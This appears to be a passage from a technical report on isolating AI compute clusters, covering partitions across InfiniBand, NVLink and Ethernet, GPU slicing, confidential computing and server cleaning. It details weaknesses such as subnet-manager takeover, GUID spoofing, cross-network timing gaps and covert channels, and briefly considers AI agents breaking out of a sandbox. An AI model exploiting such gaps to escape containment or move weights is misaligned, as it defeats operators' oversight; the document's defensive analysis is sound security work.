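Fixed partitions waste more capacity but are easier to check, because an inspector can compare the cabling and settings with a plan that rarely changes. Adjustable partitions recover some of that capacity by reassigning machines to partitions with more work. Zeng and colleagues' scheduler offers a similar choice for quotas. In its isolated mode, a tenant can use only its own quota. In its shared mode, tenants can borrow unused quota, which the owner can take back by stopping the borrower's jobs. Stopping jobs wastes time and can repeatedly delay low-priority work.

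An operator can get most of the saving in spares by making only a few of them movable. Suppose each of the five partitions keeps five spares, and the operator holds five more servers that belong to no partition and contain no data. If these shared servers can join any partition immediately, about 30 spares in total cover all five partitions at once 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 when every spare is fixed to one partition. In practice a server takes hours to join, so a partition has to tolerate a short delay on the rare days when its own five spares are not enough.

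How the partitions are separated limits how often machines can move between them. Moving machines between partitions with dedicated networks requires recabling, so transfers are likely to be occasional and to involve whole racks. If the partitions share switches, the operator can change the settings quickly but still has to clean and check the server.

### Moving a server between partitions

A safe transfer has five steps, and the order matters:

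1. **Drain.** The scheduler stops sending jobs to the server. Running jobs finish, or save a checkpoint and continue elsewhere. The operator then closes open sessions and revokes the server's keys and passwords for the old partition.
2. **Erase.** The operator clears the disks and the memory of the processor and accelerators, and reinstalls the firmware.
3. **Reconfigure.** The operator removes the server from the old partition's scale-out, storage, user-facing and management networks, holds it on an isolated network, and only then prepares its connections to the new partition. At no point should it be able to reach both.
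4. **Verify.** Tests confirm that the firmware and software are the approved versions, that the server can't reach its old partition on any network, and that it works at full speed.
5. **Admit.** Someone with authority over the new partition approves the server, which then receives new credentials and its first job. Both partitions record the transfer.

The speed test matters because slow servers often report no error. *Guard* (2026) combined monitoring during training with offline tests of suspect servers, and the variation in training speed between runs fell from 20 percent to 1 percent.

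Full checks on a server can take hours. On a platform with about 2,000 accelerators, described in *SIGMA* (2025), engineers initially needed an average of 55.5 hours to return a server to use and later reduced this to 5 hours, most of it for validation. These servers were returning after faults, so the figures are only a rough guide to transfers between partitions. At 5 hours per move, a server that changes sides every evening and returns every morning would lose 10 of every 24 hours, so daily lending across a strong boundary probably makes little sense.

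Frequent moves therefore put pressure on operators to shorten the erasing and checking, and create more chances for mistakes. If one move in 1,000 leaves an old key or network rule in place, an operator who moves 20 servers a year makes that mistake about once in 50 years, while one who moves 20 a day makes it about seven times a year. Cisco, which sells software to automate network settings, warns that access rules updated by hand do not keep up when job placement changes quickly.

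Automating the transfer of servers between partitions reduces manual errors, but the software needs permission to change the settings of both partitions. An attacker who takes over the software can connect the partitions or transfer a server without erasing it. Any server that moves may also carry secrets or malicious firmware. An operator can limit these dangers by keeping the most sensitive partition at a fixed size, with enough spare servers of its own, and moving servers only among the other partitions.

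## Dividing the networks between accelerators

Moving a server between partitions means changing its membership of several networks, each of which divides machines differently. InfiniBand uses numeric keys, NVLink uses lists of GPUs stored on the rack's switches, and Ethernet uses separate routing tables. An operator has to configure the same boundary three times and make sure the configurations agree. An "InfiniBand partition" or an "NVLink partition" divides only that one network, so a partition of the cluster usually needs one of each, plus matching Ethernet settings.

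### InfiniBand partition keys

A central program, the subnet manager, configures an InfiniBand network. It discovers the switches and network cards, gives each port an address and sets the routes between them. In NVIDIA's equipment it usually runs as part of a management product called Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). The subnet manager also decides which ports may communicate, in a process that NVIDIA describes roughly as follows:

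1. An administrator tells UFM which ports belong together. UFM identifies each port by its GUID, a 64-bit number stored on the network card.
2. The subnet manager writes the partition's key into a table on each member's card. If the operator has turned on enforcement by switches, it also writes the key into the switch port that the card plugs into.
3. A program that opens a connection selects an entry from the card's table by its position. It cannot supply a key of its own. The card then puts the key in the header of every packet.
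4. The switch drops any packet whose key is not listed for that port, and the receiving card checks the key again.

Ports that share no key cannot exchange data, even though cables and switches connect them.

A partition key has 16 bits. Fifteen of them identify the partition, and the last shows whether the port is a full or limited member. Two ports can communicate if their 15 bits match and at least one of them is a full member. An operator could make a shared file server a full member and the servers that use it limited members, so that they can all reach the file server but not one another. A port can belong to several partitions. An intruder who controls a server in two partitions can relay data between them, so such servers need as much protection as any other crossing point.

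Every InfiniBand network has a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach all the devices. If every server is a full member of it, any server can send data to any other, regardless of how the operator has set up the other partitions. According to NVIDIA's user manual for UFM, server ports join the default partition as full members unless the operator changes the setting. The subnet manager also makes every port a full member when it cannot find or read its partition file, according to NVIDIA's description of the file format, so losing that file lets all the servers communicate. Operators can keep servers separate by making them limited members of the default partition, which they can then use to communicate with the subnet manager but not with one another.

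### What the different keys do

InfiniBand uses the word "key" for several numbers with quite different purposes:

| Key | Purpose | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Partition key | Marks a packet as belonging to a partition | Little, unless the subnet manager has also listed his port or he can bypass the checks |
| Management key | Authorises changes to a card's or switch's settings | Rewrite that device's settings, including its table of partition keys |
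| Memory key | Authorises reads or writes in one registered region of memory | Read or change that region from another machine in the same partition |
| Queue key | Lets a program reject unexpected messages when it receives from many senders without a fixed connection | Send that program messages that it will accept |
| Subnet manager key | Authorises one subnet manager to take over from another | Help a rival manager take control of the whole network |

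NVIDIA's security overview describes these keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations. A device compares the key in a packet with the one in its own table and drops the packet if they differ. Because the keys don't encrypt anything, anyone who taps a cable or takes over a switch can read the data and the keys sent with it.

In an article for developers, NVIDIA describes tenants on a shared InfiniBand network as "cryptographically and logically separated". But its security overview explains the mechanism in much more detail, and nothing in that mechanism justifies the word "cryptographically". A tenant who needs protection from someone with access to the cables has to encrypt the data or the links.

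### If someone takes over the subnet manager

Whoever controls the subnet manager controls every InfiniBand boundary. They can add their own port to any partition, and the cards and switches will enforce the new membership as strictly as the old one. The second check at the switch does not prevent this, because the switch and the card get their tables from the same subnet manager.

An attacker's easiest route into the network may be an ordinary login to UFM. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook*, a guide for sites with several tenants, sets the administrator's initial UFM password to 123456, allows a new password as short as four characters, and includes a sample access token that is valid for ten years. An attacker with such a token needs none of the InfiniBand keys. Operators should therefore give the server that runs UFM the same protection as the management network and replace its access tokens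 far more often than every ten years.

An attacker without a login can try to impersonate the subnet manager by sending management packets directly to cards and switches. The management key is supposed to prevent this, but how well it does so depends on its settings. At the lowest protection level, a device includes its key in the reply to a routine query, so anyone who can send the query can get the key. The runbook selects a level at which devices ignore any management packet without the right key, and it gives each port its own key. The cloud provider Oracle does the same and changes the keys daily. A single leaked key exposes every device in a network that uses one management key throughout, as Oracle reports most InfiniBand installations do.

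The protection can also expire. When a device receives a wrong management key, it reports this to the subnet manager and waits for a response. If none arrives within a set time, the device stops requiring the key so that a replacement manager can recover the device. An attacker could exploit this while the real manager is down. An operator can set the waiting time to unlimited, but recovery after a failure may then take more work.

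An attacker could also set up a rival subnet manager and have it take over. Subnet managers normally compare priority settings to determine which one is in charge. The subnet manager key stops a rival that does not have it, and the active manager can also ignore takeover requests from any manager not on an approved list. The runbook's example generates the key with a shell function that was not designed to produce secrets, so operators would do better to use a cryptographic random number generator.

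The most direct defence is to prevent tenants' servers from sending subnet management packets. NVIDIA's network cards have a firewall in their firmware for this purpose. Oracle locks it with a private key before handing over a server, so that even a customer with full control of the operating system can't turn it off.

### Weaknesses of RDMA isolation and the vendors' response

Much of the public documentation on InfiniBand security comes from NVIDIA, which makes the equipment. Oracle's account is useful because Oracle rents entire servers to customers and has to assume that some customers are hostile. InfiniBand was designed for supercomputers, where one organisation runs a machine that many people use. Oracle found few public instructions for any other situation, so it had to work out much of its design by consulting the vendor, reading the specifications and running its own laboratory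 tests.

One serious problem Oracle discovered was that a customer with full control of a server could change the GUIDs that determine partition membership. The customer could give their card the GUID of a card in another customer's partition. At best, the subnet manager would detect the duplicate and disconnect both cards, which would also cut off the other customer. If the genuine card was offline, the subnet manager would not detect a duplicate.

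Oracle's solution is to give the subnet manager a complete map of the network. The company records the GUIDs when it assembles each rack and combines them with the planned cabling, so the map shows which card belongs on which switch port. If a GUID appears on the wrong port, the subnet manager disables that port and leaves the genuine card connected. Oracle automatically updates the map after every repair, because otherwise the subnet manager would reject legitimate replacements.

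NVIDIA now acknowledges the same weakness in its security overview and recommends the same kind of map. It also warns that a compromised card can misreport its type and pose as a switch, which the map would reveal too. UFM now offers security profiles that each apply a group of settings. The "Bare Metal Cloud" profile turns on separation by partition keys. The "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" profile adds protected management keys, restrictions based on GUIDs and limits on how fast a server can send management requests.

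These weaknesses have known remedies, but a network is protected only if its operator has turned them on. The evidence that they work is also limited, because Oracle sells the service it describes and reports no independent attack test of the finished design.

A separate weakness is that some RDMA cards issued memory keys in predictable patterns. Researchers have shown that this allowed an attacker to guess a key and access another program's memory. Partition keys don't prevent such guessing, but they restrict it to machines in the same partition. Guessing remains a concern when teams that don't fully trust one another share a partition.

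### NVLink partitions within a rack

An NVLink partition is a group of GPUs that can reach one another over NVLink but cannot reach GPUs outside the group. In a 72-GPU rack, the GPUs are spread over 18 servers, which NVIDIA calls compute trays, and they initially all belong to one default partition. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to give half the trays to each of two partitions:

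1. The operator logs in to the rack's lead NVLink switch and deletes the default partition.
2. He creates two empty partitions. The rack can support 1,024 multicast groups, which the switches use to send the same data to several GPUs at once, and he reserves 512 for each partition.
3. He assigns the GPUs one at a time, 36 to each partition.
4. He resets the GPUs or reboots the trays. Until then, the servers do not report the correct partition numbers.

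Each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time, and partitions do not share links. The NVLink switches enforce the division, so a tenant can't undo it from a server's operating system. But anyone who can log in to the lead switch can change it, so access to that switch needs the same protection as access to UFM. NVIDIA warns that changing the partitions disrupts running work and recommends pausing users' jobs first.

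These partitions divide only NVLink. If the two halves of the rack remain in the same InfiniBand partition, their GPUs can still exchange data by RDMA over the scale-out network. NVIDIA also points out that NVLink partitions don't separate storage.

NVIDIA advises customers to check whether they need NVLink partitions, because the job scheduler and IMEX domains often provide enough isolation. IMEX is a software service that lets GPUs in different servers share memory, and an IMEX domain is a group of servers allowed to do so. NVIDIA doesn't give an exact test for when the scheduler and IMEX domains are enough, but says NVLink partitions are mainly for separating tenants under strict security requirements.

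The choice can reasonably depend on who controls the servers' operating systems. IMEX runs as a service on each server, so a tenant with administrator rights could change its settings. The weaker arrangement may be enough for teams in one company that submit jobs through a scheduler and have no administrator rights. It is a poor choice for outside customers who rent whole servers.

### Ethernet routing tables and overlays

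Ethernet carries users' traffic and usually storage traffic, and in some clusters it also connects the accelerators. Operators commonly divide it by giving each tenant a separate routing table, which lists the addresses that the tenant's traffic can reach and how to get there. An overlay network keeps the tenants' traffic apart while it crosses the same cables. If server A sends a packet to server B, it travels like this:

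1. The device at the edge of the network, which is either a switch or the network card in server A, looks up B in the routing table for A's tenant. If B belongs to another tenant, the table normally has no entry for it and the device drops the packet.
2. If the table does contain B, the device wraps the packet in an outer packet labelled with the tenant's network number.
3. The switches in between forward the outer packet without using the addresses inside it.
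4. The edge device next to B removes the outer packet, uses the network number to select the right routing table, and delivers the original packet.

The usual format for these outer packets is VXLAN, which allows about 16 million network numbers. Like an InfiniBand key, a VXLAN number labels traffic but does not encrypt it.

Tenants rarely need complete isolation on Ethernet, because they typically share a storage system. Netris' *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a paper from a company that sells network automation software, recommends putting the storage in its own network and copying only selected routes between that network and each tenant's. Each tenant can then reach the storage but has no route to the other tenants. A mistake in the list of copied routes can connect two tenants, so the list needs careful review.

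Either the switches or the servers' network cards can separate tenants at the edge of the network. Netris configures the switches so that each port belongs to a tenant's routing table. NVIDIA's Infra Controller software assigns whole servers to tenants and uses BlueField network cards, which have their own processors and operating systems. According to NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, each card keeps a separate routing table for every tenant network it serves, and the operator does not have to reconfigure the nearby switches. This makes changes easier, but the boundary between tenants depends on a card in every server, and each card needs security updates.

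The two companies' designs also restrict servers that have no tenant. Infra Controller keeps such a server on an administrative network, and does the same if the server's configuration is unknown (NVIDIA calls this "fail-closed"). On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, a server cannot use the accelerator network until it has authenticated itself and Oracle's control plane has assigned its switch port to a cluster.

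### Enforcement inside and outside the tenant's reach

A tenant who rents a whole server usually has full control of its operating system, and so does an intruder who breaks in deeply enough. Any rule in that operating system is then theirs to change. The location of the device that enforces a boundary therefore matters more than the type of network:

| Where the rule is enforced | Examples | How someone who controls the server could attack it |
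|---|---|---|
| The server's operating system | IMEX domains, software firewalls, overlays that run on the server | Change the settings or turn the software off |
| Firmware on an ordinary network card | InfiniBand partition tables, the firewall for management packets | Exploit a flaw in the firmware, or change the card's GUID if the subnet manager has no map |
| A network card with its own processor | Ethernet routing tables on BlueField cards | Attack the card from the server, or reconfigure it if the operator has left that possible |
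| A switch | InfiniBand key checks, NVLink partitions, Ethernet routing tables | Find a flaw in the switch, or steal a login for the software that configures it |

Software on the server can prevent accidents, and it may be enough when no user has administrator rights. At least one check has to happen elsewhere to protect against a hostile administrator. Oracle checks InfiniBand keys on both the network card and the switch, and it only allows firmware with a valid signature on the card. If a customer defeated the card's check, the switch would still drop the packets.

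A BlueField card's mode determines whether a tenant can interfere with the network boundary. Netris lists three modes. In NIC mode, the card works like an ordinary network card. In DPU mode, the card's own processor handles traffic before the server does. Zero-trust mode also prevents the server's administrator from controlling the card. Anyone assessing a cluster should check which mode its cards use, because the model number does not indicate it.

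### One tenant from request to release

Suppose one tenant rents 16 of the 18 servers in a 72-GPU rack, and another tenant has the remaining two. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a design in which each server has four scale-out network cards and one BlueField card. In that design, if the scale-out network is InfiniBand, the first tenant's boundary requires 144 correct assignments: 64 GPUs to an NVLink partition, 64 ports to an InfiniBand partition, and a routing table to each of 16 BlueField cards.

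NVIDIA's *Networking integrations* sets out how Infra Controller coordinates such changes. For this tenant, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. **Definition.** The tenant creates an Ethernet network, an InfiniBand partition and an NVLink partition in the controller. The controller reserves an unused InfiniBand key. At this point the NVLink partition is only a database entry.
2. **Allocation.** The tenant requests 16 servers and asks for them to be close together, since GPUs in different racks cannot share memory over NVLink. The controller selects the servers and records which partitions each of them should belong to.
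3. **Configuration.** A program on each BlueField card fetches the new settings and confirms that it has applied them. Separate monitoring programs for InfiniBand and NVLink compare the recorded plan with the actual network and correct any differences. By default, each of them runs every 60 seconds.
4. **Start.** The controller does not start the tenant's operating system on a server until all three networks match the plan. Changes therefore can't leave the tenant's own software running on a half-configured server at this stage.
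5. **Release.** When the tenant gives up the servers, the controller reboots them into a cleaning system and moves their BlueField cards back to the administrative network. It also removes the ports from the InfiniBand partition and the GPUs from the NVLink partition.
6. **Cleaning and return.** The controller erases the disks, checks the memory-clearing setting and any firmware measurements that the site requires, and compares the hardware with its inventory. Only then can another tenant get the servers.

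NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes the last two steps in more detail. Their order differs from the transfer procedure in the previous section, where the operator erases a server before changing its networks. Either order can be safe as long as both steps finish before the new tenant's software starts.

The checks at release prevent what NVIDIA calls a "ghost instance", a server that a tenant has released but that can still communicate with the tenant's other machines. NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* describes an alert that stays on a server until the monitor confirms that all the server's ports have been removed from the old partition. No other tenant can get the server while the alert is active. If UFM is unreachable, the server may sit idle for a long time, but this is much better than giving the next tenant access to the previous tenant's network.

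Operators can bypass some of these checks with Infra Controller's "force delete" command, which is meant for servers that do not respond properly and skips the normal release steps. NVIDIA has added separate cleanup for that case, but its *Instance and Fabric Issues* still advises operators to find the blocked step and fix its cause before they consider force deletion.

### When one network changes before another

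The risk of a mismatch is greatest when a tenant changes the network membership of a running server. The checks at the start and end of a rental do not cover this case. Infra Controller shows that the server is still being configured, but the tenant's software keeps running.

Suppose the tenant has two projects with different overseers and moves one server from project A to project B. The BlueField card switches to B's routing table after 5 seconds, and the InfiniBand monitor runs 45 seconds later. In between, the server is on B's Ethernet network but still on A's InfiniBand network, so a program on it could fetch data from A by RDMA and send it to B.

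Each InfiniBand port in this rack can carry about 100 gigabytes per second. In 45 seconds, one port could move up to 4.5 terabytes, enough for four copies of the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples. The program would still need valid memory keys or help from another machine in project A. The delay could be longer than a minute if the monitor can't reach UFM.

Even the InfiniBand change may not be instantaneous. According to NVIDIA, the monitor first adds ports to the partitions they should be in, then removes them from those they should not be in. If it follows that order for the server in the example, the server's ports will briefly belong to both projects.

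Netris warns that updates take effect at different speeds on different networks, which briefly leaves isolation incomplete, and that a failed change can be difficult to reverse on all of them. The company sells software to solve this problem, so it has a reason to emphasise it, but NVIDIA's documentation, which describes separate timers for InfiniBand and NVLink, supports the basic point.

The transfer procedure from the previous section avoids this overlap because the server leaves all of A's networks before it joins any of B's. The simplest way to get the same effect here is to release the server and request it again for project B. That takes longer, but it also erases the disks and brings the server back under the controller's checks.

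The same delay applies to reversing unauthorised changes. If someone with access to UFM adds a port to another tenant's partition, the monitor should remove it on its next run, up to a minute later by default. This limits the harm from accidental changes well but gives less protection against an attacker, who could copy a lot of data in that minute or keep repeating the change. Operators should therefore investigate any change the monitor reverses, as well as continuously checking the configuration.

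The software never corrects some mismatches because it treats them as valid. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* explains that several of a tenant's Ethernet networks can use the same NVLink partition, which NVIDIA allows to give customers more flexibility. Two projects could then have separate routing tables and InfiniBand keys while their GPUs in the same rack can still share memory. Every monitor would report that the network matches the plan. To find the problem, someone has to compare the plans for the three networks with one another and with the boundary the operator intended.

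## Separating workloads on shared servers and chips

Network boundaries do not separate two workloads on the same server, because data can pass between them without reaching a switch. Operators still run multiple workloads on one server because many jobs are too small to fill it. Software on the server, circuits in the accelerator, or both must then keep the workloads apart, and each arrangement depends on something the workloads still share.

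### From containers to whole servers

A container is a packaged program with its own view of the server's files and running programs. All containers on a server use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel can break out of a container and take over the server.

A stronger sandbox adds a layer between the container and that kernel. Google's gVisor handles most of the program's requests itself, so fewer reach the kernel, while Kata Containers runs each container inside a small virtual machine. gVisor provides less protection when the program uses a GPU, because it has to forward many GPU commands to the server's GPU driver, which runs with the kernel's privileges.

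Each virtual machine on a server has its own operating system, including the kernel. A program called the hypervisor divides the server's processors and memory among the virtual machines, and a flaw in the hypervisor can expose all of them.

Operators can also divide an accelerator. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one GPU into as many as seven slices, each with its own computing units and share of memory. Time-slicing, a looser method, lets programs take turns on the whole chip and relies on the driver to keep their memory separate.

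| Boundary | What each workload has to itself | Shared component whose failure breaks the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Its view of files and programs | The kernel, or the software that starts containers |
| Container with a stronger sandbox | An extra layer in front of the kernel | The sandbox software, and the GPU driver if commands pass through to it |
| Virtual machine | An operating system | The hypervisor |
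| Slice of an accelerator | Some of the chip's computing units and memory | The chip's firmware, and any circuits that the slices still share |
| Whole accelerator | A chip and its memory | The hypervisor, and the hardware that limits which memory each device can reach |
| Whole server | All the hardware in the server | The management network, and firmware that an earlier tenant may have changed |

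Containers and virtual machines separate workloads on a server's CPUs, while GPU slices and whole-accelerator assignments separate them on its GPUs. A workload needs a boundary on both. If seven teams each have a slice of one GPU but run in ordinary containers, one flaw in the shared operating system kernel could expose all seven teams' data, however well the slices work.

Tenants can also harm one another without crossing a boundary. Guo and Tomlinson mention tenants using up shared capacity and deliberately attacking others through power use or heat. Giving tenants separate servers stops them competing for processors and memory, but the servers may still share power and cooling.

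In the hypothetical laboratory, boundaries within servers matter most in the agent sandbox, because agents there run unreviewed code. Giving each job its own virtual machine with whole accelerators seems reasonable, since an agent that broke out could reach other agents' experiments but no valuable weights.

### Published escapes and leaks

Some of the most serious container escapes on GPU servers came from the software that connects containers to GPUs. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use. Anyone who could run their own container on an affected server could take full control of the server, including other tenants' data and models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. An earlier flaw in the same toolkit had needed a second fix in early 2025 because the first fix was incomplete. Running each tenant's containers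 in a separate virtual machine would have confined the attacker to one tenant's data.

Memory-disturbance attacks corrupt data instead of reading it. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows, even if those rows hold another user's data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025, cited by Guo and Tomlinson) showed that this works on a GPU. The researchers changed eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, and a single changed bit was enough to cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 percent to below 1 percent. NVIDIA advised turning on error correction, which repairs single changed bits but can slow inference on that card by up to 10 percent and takes up about 6 percent of its memory. The researchers found no changed bits on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, but this does not prove that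 the A100 is immune.

Slices of one GPU can leak information through circuits that the slicing does not divide. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) cites a 2023 study of Multi-Instance GPU which found that slices shared a cache used to look up memory addresses, and that programs in two slices could use it to signal each other secretly. The danger to an ordinary tenant is modest because both programs have to cooperate. It matters more if an operator relies on slices to stop a hijacked program from sending secrets out. Software can't divide a cache that the chip's designers left shared, so a workload that needs this containment should have a whole accelerator.

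### Confidential computing

None of these boundaries protects tenants from the operator. Tenants who need that protection have to add confidential computing, which runs their work in a trusted execution environment that even the hypervisor cannot read or alter. For GPU work, this environment is usually a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key and decrypts the data only inside the chip.

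The tenant also needs to know that the isolation is real. Attestation provides signed evidence from the hardware about which firmware and software a machine is running. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The tenant can then arrange for a decryption key to go only to a machine whose evidence passes verification.

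The GPU produces separate evidence. Gu and colleagues worked out how this happens on NVIDIA's H100 by intercepting communication between the driver and the chip:

1. A checking program in the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates. The chain links the GPU to NVIDIA through an identity key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture.
2. The program replaces the top certificate with its own trusted copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it. It then asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
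3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing a hash of some part of its firmware or configuration.
4. The program downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means that the GPU has failed.

The tenant therefore relies on NVIDIA to vouch for the GPU's identity, supply the reference values and report revoked certificates. A partition with no internet access needs local copies of the reference values and revocation records, and a safe way to update them.

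### Loading encrypted weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design for running a model on someone else's machines without revealing its weights. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. Combined with NVIDIA's method for moving data into the GPU, the process looks like this:

1. The model owner and the operator review the source code of a small program that will load and run the model. They compile it separately and check that the results are identical, so neither can add a hidden function. Its hash becomes the approved value.
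2. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, and encrypts that key with a second key that never leaves a key management system. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary storage.
3. The operator starts the program in a trusted execution environment. The program can communicate only through a tunnel to the host server, which it uses to copy in the encrypted weights.
4. The program creates a one-time pair of keys. It sends the public one to the key management system with its attestation evidence and the encrypted data key.
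5. The key management system checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the program's public key and sends it back.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the confidential virtual machine. It encrypts them again for the GPU, which decrypts them into its protected memory.

The operator's software carries all these messages, but only in encrypted form. The GPU must also pass attestation before step 6; otherwise, the program could deliver the weights to a GPU whose protections are off.

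Much of the risk moves to the key management system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if it belongs to a cloud account, an attacker with an administrator's login can edit the rules on who may decrypt and then request the key. Running it on the owner's hardware avoids this, but the owner has to build it securely and connect it to the cloud over an outside network. The key management system can also run inside the trusted execution environment, as RAND's SL4 and SL5 in effect require. That is difficult on some current systems because they give the environment no permanent storage for the keys.

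Old versions of the loading program are another danger. If engineers replace a flawed version but leave its hash on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation, exploit the flaw and get the weights. Operators should remove a version's hash as soon as they retire that version. For very sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system disconnected except when a server needs to load weights.

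The design covers inference only, so it does not protect an unencrypted copy that remains on the training servers.

### What accelerators leave to the processor

NVIDIA's GPUs cannot provide confidential computing on their own. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the server's processor must support either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, the features that create confidential virtual machines. They recommend SEV-SNP, a newer version of AMD's feature that also protects against memory tampering. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives any, and can configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection too.

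Data usually passes between a confidential virtual machine and a GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it. A newer method, TDISP, lets the GPU exchange data directly with the virtual machine over an encrypted link, but the CPU and GPU must both support it.

Gu and colleagues found gaps in how the H100 protects traffic between the driver and the GPU. The driver and GPU encrypt the contents of their commands but leave much of the metadata readable. Someone who controls the host could follow the progress of commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. The duration of large transfers can also reveal their size. The researchers did not recover weights or user data this way. They reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata as well.

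They also tested the firewall that blocks the host from the GPU's control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the addresses they read returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't judge whether they are harmless.

It is less clear whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not and that its successor, Blackwell, does, but its authors had no Blackwell GPU in confidential mode to test. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested Blackwell and describe its memory as protected by a firewall without encryption. They based this on earlier H100 research and on the GPU's nearly unchanged speed, but fast encryption hardware might also leave speed nearly unchanged. Operators should not count on encrypted GPU memory without a clear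 answer from NVIDIA.

When a model needs several GPUs, the same question applies to the links between them. On H100 systems, NVIDIA offers a mode that leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. In this mode, one tenant gets all the connected GPUs, and attestation also covers the NVLink switches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so confidential tenants can share the switches. Yin and Wang ran two such tenants at once on an eight-GPU server, with two GPUs each, and each tenant could see only its own GPUs. Neither could verify the switches' routing tables or the operator's software that set them, so a tenant who distrusts the operator still has to trust that software. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a whole rack for the newer Vera Rubin system, and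 buyers should ask whether attestation there includes the switches.

Confidential computing slows work mainly when data moves between the processor and GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, large calculations ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed, but a single program's transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Serving language models lost 13 to 27 percent of throughput, so an operator would need roughly 15 to 37 percent more GPUs to serve the same number of users. Changing one software setting recovered 57 percent of the loss in one test. Loading a model with 120 billion weights took 287 seconds with the standard software and 8.4 seconds after they redesigned the loading process. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, and most of the results on their fastest server come from single runs, so the tests are better evidence of where the slowdown occurs than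 of its exact size.

### Physical attacks

The makers of these chips do not promise protection against every attacker with physical access to the hardware. NVIDIA's threat model includes attackers who tap the link between processor and GPU or remove the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that it excludes attacks that open the chip package to probe the memory inside, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Confidential computing also can't guarantee that a workload keeps running, because the operator can always switch the server off.

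In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, a much cheaper attack that works against the processor. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard type. The parts cost under $1,000, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker could run GPU work without protection and still present valid evidence that the protection was on. Two similar attacks on older memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier.

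SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. SecurityWeek pointed out that the attack requires physical access to the server, so an intruder with only network access can't use it. But attestation evidence shows which processor signed it, not where that processor is. An attacker could therefore extract the keys from their own server and use them to impersonate a protected machine elsewhere. A key management system can block this by accepting evidence only from processors on the model owner's list, provided that nobody has tampered with the listed machines.

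The hypothetical laboratory's evaluation partition relies on confidential computing to hide the evaluator's test questions. But the laboratory owns the servers, so its staff can open them and might be able to read the questions with equipment like that used for TEE.fail. The evaluator therefore needs some control over physical access, such as seals that her own staff inspect, or servers in a building that the laboratory does not run.

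### When a server passes to another tenant

Cleaning a server for its next tenant takes much more than reinstalling the operating system:

| Where something can remain | How to erase it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Reset the GPU and overwrite its memory | Write a known pattern before a trial reset, then search for it afterwards |
| Server memory | Cut the power and clear the memory at startup | Confirm that the startup setting is on |
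| Disks | Use the drive's built-in sanitise command, or destroy the encryption key | Read the drive's completion report and sample some blocks |
| Firmware on the motherboard and cards | Rewrite it from signed copies | Compare its hashes and version numbers with the manufacturer's |
| Management controller | Rewrite its firmware, delete its accounts and settings, issue new passwords | Compare the firmware's hash and list the remaining accounts |

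Confidential computing simplifies some steps in handing a server to a new tenant. Data left in the server's memory is unreadable once the processor discards the virtual machine's temporary key. Gu and colleagues describe a reset in which the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again. The setting that turns on the GPU's confidential mode is stored in a separate chip and takes effect only after a reset, so a new tenant should verify the mode through attestation instead of trusting the operator's records.

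Ordinary overwriting is unreliable on solid-state disks because they keep spare blocks that the operating system cannot reach. The sanitise command erases those blocks too. Destroying the encryption key is faster, but it works only if all data written to the disk was encrypted and no copy of the key survives elsewhere.

Firmware is the hardest part of a server to clean. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in the motherboard's startup firmware can survive a new operating system, a replacement disk and a factory reset. They consider such attacks feasible when a tenant rents a whole server or breaks into its management controller. Network cards, GPUs and storage controllers also have their own firmware that needs checking.

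The order of cleaning matters because a compromised lower layer can undo the cleaning of the layers above it. The management controller can rewrite the startup firmware, which runs before any program that erases disks. The operator should therefore clean the management controller first, then the startup firmware and the cards, and finally the memory and disks. Compromised firmware can also falsely report that an update succeeded. A hardware root of trust, a small protected component that checks firmware before it runs, gives more reliable evidence than the firmware's own report.

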